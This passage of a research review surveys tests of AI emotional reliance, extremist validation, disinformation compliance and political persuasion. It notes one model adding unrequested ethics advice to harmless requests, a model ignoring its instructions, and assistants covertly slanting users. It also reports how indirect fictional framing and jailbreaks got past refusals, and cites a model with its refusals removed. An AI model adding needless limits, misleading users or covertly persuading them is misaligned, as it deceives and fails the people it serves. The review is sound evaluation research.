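The voice results are less encouraging. Both new models improved a great deal on artificial prompts, but neither improved on prompts from real users. On those prompts, emotional reliance was the only category in which the larger model's score fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who keep pushing. One would expect attachment to form in those same conditions, so the prompts from real users are the better guide.

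By September 2026 OpenAI had separate rules for teenagers. The company says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than its predecessor on the teenage version of the emotional-reliance test. OpenAI warns again that the test cases are deliberately hard and that the results don't show how often the model fails in normal use.

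Before the GPT-4o card appeared, Google had already red-teamed an AI tutor for a related problem, harmful anthropomorphism. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) describes automatic tests of whether the tutor pretended to be human, to have written the lesson material or to be able to act in the real world. Google also checked that the tutor responded appropriately when people in user studies disclosed something sensitive. Google's approach was to look for false claims by the model that could encourage a bond, while OpenAI examines how its model treats a bond that may already exist.

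All of these tests measure whether a model behaves as its developer intended. They don't cover an operator who instructs a model to make people dependent on it. OpenAI's addendum did include tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, but they covered crime, violence, sexual content and a category that combined abuse, disinformation and hate, not emotional reliance. Red-teamers for the voice models examined both emotional reliance and "scams and manipulation", but OpenAI does not report whether anyone tried the two together. A score of 97.6% is therefore weak evidence of what a fraudster could do with the same model and a different system prompt, and no evidence about an open-weight model.

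### Chatbots and simulated extremists

A July 2026 study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, came closer to examining harmful influence. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested seven general-purpose chatbots and three AI companions. Analysts pretended to be users interested in antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. For each topic, they played someone curious or aggrieved, someone already convinced, and someone who wanted to act on extremist beliefs. Two analysts each tried every combination of topic and role on every system, producing 180 conversations of up to ten prompts each and about 1,800 replies in total.

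The analysts began with fixed prompts and then followed a loose script. They scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). A 4 meant the reply clearly validated or reinforced harmful beliefs or hostility. Each system gave about 180 replies.

| System | Type | Average risk | Replies scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab.ai) | General-purpose, fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
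| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama, through Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.AI | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |

Excluding Arya, about one reply in 30 was high-risk. The companions gave 33 of these 54 replies, although they made up a third of the systems. They were also more likely to accept a user's claims. Nomi accepted them without challenge in 49% of its replies and Replika in 42.5%, compared with 7% or less for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. Replika's safeguards sometimes produced odd replies, such as thanking the user for a pair of jeans in response to an antisemitic prompt.

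Dukić and colleagues conclude that companions may pose a greater risk of radicalisation, but they advise caution because they tested only three. Nomi alone accounts for two thirds of the companions' high-risk replies, and Character.AI scored better on average than Gemini. ISD also set up the companions as friends who were "edgy", "judgement-free" and unafraid to speak the truth. Those instructions would probably make any chatbot, companion or not, challenge a user less.

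ISD recorded separately whether each reply validated the user's feelings, and this was a poor predictor of risk. ChatGPT validated feelings in 43% of its replies and never gave a high-risk one, while Nomi did so in only 16% and gave more high-risk replies than any other mainstream system. A chatbot can apparently sympathise with a user's anger and still reject their explanation for it. If this holds more widely, agreeing with users' claims is more dangerous than being friendly.

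Risk also rose during conversations. The mainstream systems averaged 1.6 on the first reply and 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi's average rose by 1.5 points, while Claude's did not rise. In some conversations, Nomi rejected an extremist narrative at the start and had adopted it by the end. The rise may be partly a product of the method, because ISD asked analysts to improvise where they saw a model validate something harmful. A system that did so once would then face harder questions than one that did not. Still, the finding is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 admission that it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations, and some people talk to a companion for months, far longer than ten exchanges.

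These results have the same limits as other red-teaming. They show that popular chatbots will sometimes endorse extremist claims, but not how often real users get such replies, because few users behave like ISD's analysts. The analysts weren't attached to the chatbots, and nobody measured whether a reply changed anyone's mind. ISD notes that little data connects such conversations to real-world action. None of the systems encouraged violence, and nearly all argued against it when it came up.

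Arya is the system most relevant to concerns about a hostile operator. It belongs to Gab, a social network that far-right extremists use, and it promoted white Christian nationalist narratives in all three subject areas. It encouraged or escalated the user's views in three quarters of its replies, often by bringing in conspiracy theories that the user hadn't mentioned. It rarely showed sympathy, validating the user's feelings in only nine of its 180 replies. The Gab.ai app became available in Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026. An organisation can evidently build a chatbot that promotes its agenda and offer it to the public, though ISD did not study how many people use Arya or whether it persuades them.

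## Whether models refuse to write disinformation

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 reports that red-teaming suggested GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. GPT-4 gave testers plausible suggestions for setting two factions of a group against each other, and wrote text in several languages that favoured autocratic governments. Its tendency to make things up made it less useful for propaganda that needed reliable facts.

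OpenAI published pairs of GPT-4 replies to show what its safety training had changed. An early version wrote a Facebook comment recruiting for al-Qaeda and posts meant to frighten women in San Francisco away from abortion clinics, while the released version refused both requests. But OpenAI picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often either version refused.

### Counting compliance

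In studies that measure how often models refuse, researchers write a set of requests for false content, send each one to a model, often several times, and decide whether each reply complied. The compliance rate is the share of replies that complied, so a model that writes 45 of 50 requested posts has a rate of 90%. The wording of the requests, the choice of judge and the definition of disinformation can each change the result a great deal.

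In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) collected 19,800 replies from four OpenAI models on 11 topics, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Each time, they asked the model for a social media post by an invented character who likes to spread disinformation. When the request was worded neutrally, GPT-4 complied 99% of the time and the three older models 67% to 86% of the time. GPT-4 may have refused so much less than OpenAI's examples would suggest partly because these requests concerned familiar myths rather than terrorism.

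Tone strongly affected how often some models complied. GPT-3.5 complied with 77% of neutral requests but only 28% of curt ones, though a different system prompt raised the rate for curt requests to 94%. Tone hardly affected GPT-4. Vinay and colleagues used only one wording for each tone, so something other than curtness may have caused the drop in GPT-3.5's compliance.

*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, tested five models whose system prompts told them to give false answers about health in a scientific tone. The researchers then asked each model ten honest questions twice. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave disinformation all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so eight times, for a total of 88 out of 100 answers. RT, a trade publication on respiratory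 therapy, reports that the team also found three chatbots that answered 97% of questions with disinformation and were already publicly available in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT.

Newer models have replaced all nine of the models in these two studies, so their rates are history.

### How the test changes the rate

In November 2025, the same group sent 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six consumer chatbots (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). Thirty requests were direct, and the other 60 asked indirectly, through a character or a piece of fiction. ChatGPT and Claude never complied. Gemini refused every direct request but complied with 58 of the 60 indirect ones. Its overall compliance rate was 64%, but it would have been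 zero in a test that used only the direct requests.

Copilot, which ran on GPT-5, complied with 47% of the direct requests, while ChatGPT, which ran on the closely related GPT-5.1, complied with none. Each company adds its own instructions and filters, so these rates may reflect the product as much as the model. A product can also get worse over time, as Copilot did after refusing every direct request in the group's 2023 test.

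The definition of disinformation also matters. This test did not count a false post as disinformation if it came with a clear warning. Vinay and colleagues counted such posts, as well as posts that were only partly false. Counting posts with warnings suits a study of propagandists, who can delete the warning before they publish, while excluding them makes sense when the reader is a member of the public who sees the whole reply.

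### NATO's comparison of eight models

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, compared eight models by the percentage of adversarial prompts that drew a reply in breach of policy. The prompts ranged from plain requests to elaborate jailbreaks, so the percentage measures how well a model withstands someone trying to break it. Across the tests, plain requests succeeded 12% of the time and the most sophisticated single-prompt jailbreaks succeeded 48% of the time.

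| Model | Misinformation | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI (refusals removed) | 80% | 74.5% |

The second column covers subjects such as weapons, drugs, hate speech and planning crimes. Someone had deliberately removed the refusals from the last model, which has open weights. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia treat it as the gravest danger, but for misinformation it scored only about six points above DeepSeek-R1, which still had its safety training, compared with 44 points above it for other harmful content. Most of these developers had evidently trained their models to refuse help with weapons far more firmly than help with a false news story, so people have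 less need of a model without refusals to write disinformation than to get help making a bomb.

This compares different models, not one model before and after the change. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also don't say how many prompts they used or whose policy the replies broke, so the exact scores are hard to check.

### Newer models and real propaganda

The most informative test of 2026 models, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), uses claims that media and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran are actually spreading. It includes only claims that would do serious harm if people believed them. It leaves out those that a fact-checking model rates as true, but keeps misleading and unverifiable ones. It asks 17 models to write social media posts promoting the claims, wording the request in four ways that never mention disinformation or where the claim came from.

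A reply counts as compliance only if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. As a control, Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO. These are the July 2026 results for 11 of the models.

| Model | Wrote a post | Complied | Complied on harmless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.1% | 9.0% | 70% |
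| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.1% | 10.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.8% | 13.2% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.8% | 25.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 44.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 61.7% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7% | 63.8% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.0% | 66.5% | 91% |
| GLM 5.2 | 86.9% | 75.6% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.1% | 78.3% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 99.9% | 90.7% | 96% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, so its compliance rate would be 100% if any post counted as compliance. But in more than half of its posts, it left the claim out or removed what made it harmful. The Ministral models made the claim worse in over 60% of their replies, for example by inventing details.

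Some low rates come partly from general caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully complied with only 70% of the harmless control requests, often because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Some refusals also come from censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of requests for well-documented facts that embarrass China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests.

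Plain requests succeeded most often in this test, but in the health study Gemini refused all of the plain requests and complied with nearly all of the disguised ones. This is probably because the plain requests in the health study openly asked for falsehoods, while a plain request to write a post about a claim looks like ordinary office work.

An AI judge graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 92.3% of them. With that much error, the one-point difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 is not meaningful, but the 80-point difference between Haiku and Ministral clearly is. All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages.

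*An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of its own models, which used 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). In simulated conversations that built up an influence operation step by step, the rates fell to 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

Two tests can give opposite results on whether a new model is safer than an older one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline replies than the older Opus 4.8 in the company's new test of longer election conversations. But Quelle and colleagues found that Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of their requests, compared with about 3% for Opus 4.8. Both results may well be right, since the first test covers elections and the second covers state propaganda on any subject.

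### Help with manipulating another person

Romance-baiting uses private messages to one person rather than posts to thousands. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested whether an AI agent, meaning an assistant that can also use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, would help a user manipulate someone's feelings. In 55 of the 110 requests, the user wanted to deceive, isolate or pressure another person, or to make a demand for money seem reasonable. In the other 55, the user feared being the victim and wanted advice, so an agent that refused to discuss manipulation at all would fail those requests.

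Tan and colleagues tested only one agent, which ran on Llama 3.2 and had simulated tools. It gave harmful help with 38 of the 55 manipulative requests (69%), and a general instruction to be safe lowered the rate only to 60%. In 20 longer scenarios, where the agent could see earlier messages, it gave harmful help in 30% of cases, perhaps because the history made the user's aim clearer. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

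A filter designed for this kind of manipulation reduced harmful help to zero. The filter blocked replies that an AI judge had scored as harmful, and the same judge then counted the harmful replies that remained, so its count is limited evidence that the filter works. A second AI judge also found none, which is better evidence.

The 69% is uncertain. Three people graded a sample of 60 replies, and Tan and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Agreement was 0.90 on whether the agent had refused but only 0.49 on whether it had given harmful help. Harmful help may be harder to judge because the same advice on winning back someone's attention can be innocent or predatory, depending on who wants it. Moderation filters have also missed romance-baiting conversations.

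### Availability and harm

A compliance rate measures how easily someone can get a model to write a falsehood. An operator can choose among models, so the supply of disinformation depends on the most compliant model that writes well enough. Claude's refusals don't stop someone who downloads Ministral, and propagandists have already used open models. An operator can also retry refused requests. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, 25 attempts would produce at least one success about 90% of the time, though in practice a model may refuse some requests however often the user tries.

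Refusals matter more for work that only the strongest models can do. Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that even these models would need substantial human direction. If open models could not do this work, operators who were refused could not get the same help elsewhere, at least until open models caught up.

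Disinformation written by a model still has to reach people who believe it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its assessment of harmful content did not consider the context in which a text is used, which helps determine whether it does harm. Quelle and colleagues likewise say that they measure a model's propensity to take part in a campaign, not the campaign's effect on beliefs. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) asked people whether election disinformation was written by a human or by one of 13 models. But a reader can think a human wrote a post and still not believe it.

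Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe an automated seven-day campaign against heart medication that reached more than 85,000 people, 347 of whom began repeating its claims. They don't make clear whether this happened on real social networks or in a simulation, or how they traced a rise in searches for "natural heart supplements" to the campaign, so the figures are poor evidence of persuasion.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored high enough on the company's test of influence campaigns to fall in a range it associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the campaign's targets were simulated people.

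There is also some evidence that a model can produce more manipulative text without persuading more people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies about public policy when they explicitly steered a model towards manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs in the model's direction, while attacks on other groups were associated with more change. These are correlations, but anyone who only counted manipulative replies would be treating both tactics as equally dangerous.

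## Experiments on how far AI changes political beliefs

Researchers run randomised experiments to find out whether an AI's arguments change what people believe. Participants first rate their agreement with a political statement, usually from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to read an AI-written text, to talk with an AI that argues for the statement, or to join a control group that sees no such argument. Everyone then rates the statement again. For example, if the final ratings average 58 among people who talked with the AI and 50 in the control group, the AI moved opinion by eight points.

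Because researchers assign participants to groups at random, the groups start out alike on average, and the AI is the most likely cause of a large gap at the end. An average shift of eight points could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.

In an early test, published in 2024 as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues had GPT-3, a model from 2020, imitate articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Russia and Iran. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. A now outdated model was therefore nearly as persuasive as the original propaganda, at least when readers answered straight after reading. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy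 issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) later found in three experiments with 4,829 people that messages from openly available models shifted views even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

These early experiments used fixed texts. The largest study of conversation, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more.

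The researchers varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. The baseline in this table is the persuasive effect without the change, and both columns are in percentage points.

| Change | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
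| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most, closed models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructing the model to give facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |

When the researchers gave open models identical conversational training, the larger ones were more persuasive, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size and OpenAI had changed only the later stages of training.

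The small gain from personal information weakens the theory that companions would be dangerous persuaders because users confide in them. The models received facts such as age, gender and party, along with the participant's own explanation of their view, and no form of tailoring added more than a point. However, no model received the kind of private information a user might confide over a year, so the theory could still hold for companions that have it.

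The results for small open models may matter most to an operator. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, originally shifted opinion by about six points. The study's 2025 preprint reports that this rose to about nine when a second model chose among its draft replies, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that actors with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the big developers' safeguards. This conclusion goes a bit far, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured. Few propagandists have such data. But newer open models are much more persuasive to begin with, so an operator today may not need the second model.

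### Facts, stories and rapport

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight strategies. These included giving as much evidence as possible, telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about the other person's views and listens before arguing. In the simplest strategy, the model's only instruction was to be as persuasive as it could.

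Giving information was the most persuasive strategy, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the simple instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than the simple instruction. *How do AI models persuade?*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, reports that storytelling was also less persuasive than information. These results suggest that emotion was not the main source of persuasion.

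Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness between all the versions they tested, and 75% among the companies' own models. This is good but not decisive evidence that making more claims causes more persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims. A strategy that yields more claims might also persuade people by making the model sound more confident.

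*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by several of the same researchers, came closer to isolating the cause. It compared AI with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

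The restriction also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points. Among the human persuaders, those who said they had relied on stories, values or listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Providing information, the best strategy for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight for getting signatures. It raised the share by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping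 people plan how they would act and 23.7 for a mixture of every strategy, including emotional appeals. The increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

Presenting facts seems to be the main way to change a stranger's opinion, while no single method stands out for getting a sympathiser to act. These experiments don't test the effect of an emotional bond, and experiments on how attachment forms need to run for weeks rather than minutes.

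### Persuasion and accuracy

Models that make many claims also get a larger share of them wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all the claims in the *Science* study as accurate. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to give information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies for their persuasiveness also made the open models slightly less accurate.

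Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the combined effect of all the methods they studied for making AI more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods were probably a by-product. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent evidence, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). AISI suggests that a model told to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and turns to weaker material.

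Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that false claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as true ones. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims, since whether they thought the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. An honest campaign that wants the most persuasive chatbot therefore has to give up some accuracy, a loss that wouldn't matter to a dishonest campaign.

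### Voters and debaters

Candidates are a harder test of AI persuasion than policies, because most voters already have a favourite. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who first stated whether they preferred Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

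The AI moved people towards the candidate it supported in all three countries, and by more than video adverts usually do. Scientific American reports that the shifts were a couple of points in the US and larger in Canada and Poland, and that part of the effect remained a month later. The American shifts were much smaller than those the *Science* study found for policies. Americans had heard about Trump for nearly a decade, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new.

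Here too, the models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, some of it false. In every country, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai point out that this happened even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. An operator may therefore spread falsehoods without instructing a model to produce them.

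In the most cited experiment on personalisation, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive.

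The 64% figure was calculated from an odds ratio and is not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed. The experiment estimated that debating a GPT-4 that had people's personal details multiplied their odds of agreeing more with their opponent by 1.812, and 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. Plausible values for the odds ratio ranged widely, from 1.26 to 2.61. Without the personal details, GPT-4 was not significantly better than a human. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had these details, debating tended to push people further towards the side they had been told to defend.

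Two other studies, however, found little or no clear benefit from tailoring. The *Science* study found that it added less than a point, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one. The *Science* study deserves the most weight because it was much larger than the others. Salvi and colleagues also limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two at each stage of the debate. This left little room for facts, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more.

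GPT-4 relied on logic and factual knowledge in these debates. The humans told more stories and expressed more support and trust, but they were not more persuasive.

### Planting conspiracy theories and removing them

Early research on AI and conspiracy theories was encouraging. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. The conversations reduced their belief by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later.

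In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. A GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary GPT-4o had almost the same effects and hardly ever refused. One participant went from 49% to 99% confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour.

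People rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than the truthful AI's. Their trust in AI also rose more after it had misled them. The participants had chosen theories they found half-plausible, so the AI took their side when it argued for a theory and contradicted them when it argued against one.

Truth had some advantages. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. When the AI admitted the deception and corrected its false claims, belief fell below where it had started. But the correction was immediate and came from the same source, and real victims of propaganda can't count on that. People were also reluctant to spread theories they had come to believe. Conversations in favour of a theory had little effect on the posts participants said they would share, while conversations against one had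 a large effect.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced how much it raised belief in conspiracy theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. The model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. But the remaining effect shows that a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. Fact-checkers would have trouble catching this, since each sentence might pass a check on its own.

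The last experiment used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told the models to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always complied, although Claude models rarely did when Quelle and colleagues asked them to write state propaganda, so a model's refusal rate in one test is weak evidence of its refusal rate in another. Claude also had the largest effect of the four models while making far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini. Three compliant models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the finding that false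 claims are not what makes AI persuasive.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In all of these experiments, an AI argued with people. Security analysts worry about a different scenario, in which an assistant people already use has a hidden slant. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others kept the normal assistant, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

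Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's views differ). A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a referendum on the question, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The assistant had few chances to change people's views on basic income, which Velez and colleagues had chosen because it touches on work and money. After five weeks it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% of these people never encountered the subject. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

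Even among people who received the argument, the researchers estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more often, but their views shifted no more than other people's. A passing remark of about 50 words is apparently much less persuasive than a full argument. Users of the slanted version were also slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it.

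This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a state could quietly shift a country's opinions through its citizens' AI assistants, but it doesn't rule the idea out. The assistant was instructed to be restrained, and a bolder operator could raise the subject more often, at a greater risk of exposure. It was also an assistant for planning trips and checking facts, not a companion, and nobody measured whether users were attached to it.

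### From an average shift to a number of people

An effect in an experiment has to be multiplied by the number of people who would experience it. Suppose that a propagandist puts a persuasive chatbot in front of a million people, that 2% of them have a proper conversation with it, and that this raises support for some policy by ten percentage points among those who do. All three numbers are invented. The result is

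1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2,000 new supporters,

or 0.2% of the people reached. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, 800 of them are left.

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but some can increase more than others. In the *Science* study, combining every method made the AI about 70% more persuasive than the average version. The share of people willing to talk might be 0.1% or 20%, depending on the subject and setting, a 200-fold difference. So a propagandist would usually gain more from finding willing listeners than from improving the chatbot.

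The figures from Velez and colleagues allow a rough comparison of open and hidden persuasion. A hidden slant that shifts the vote by one point among a million users wins 10,000 votes. An open conversation shifts it by 21 points, so about 4.8% of a million people (0.01 / 0.21) would have to take part to match that. Few adverts get one person in twenty to argue about politics with an AI. But almost anyone can buy a million views of an advert, while very few organisations have a million people using their assistant. The one-point estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.6 points against the slant to 3.7 points towards it.

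Waiting for users to bring up politics would be slow. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of them, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

### Paid attention, fading effects and disclosure

Nearly all the large effects come from people who had set aside time for a paid survey in which an AI tried to persuade them. Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges for the same fee but stayed for seven on average, so they don't seem to have been bored. However, agreeing to take a survey is already unusual, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would volunteer for long political discussions with an AI.

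Most experiments also measure opinion minutes after the conversation. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured opinion again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level they could no longer detect. A single conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election, but one the night before might have a considerable effect. Regular reminders might too, though the eight-week experiment found no sign that small doses add up.

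Participants generally knew they were talking to an AI, and those in the *Nature* study knew it would try to persuade them. An operator would hide one or both of these facts. Hiding the AI may not make it more persuasive, though. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, and people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were good.

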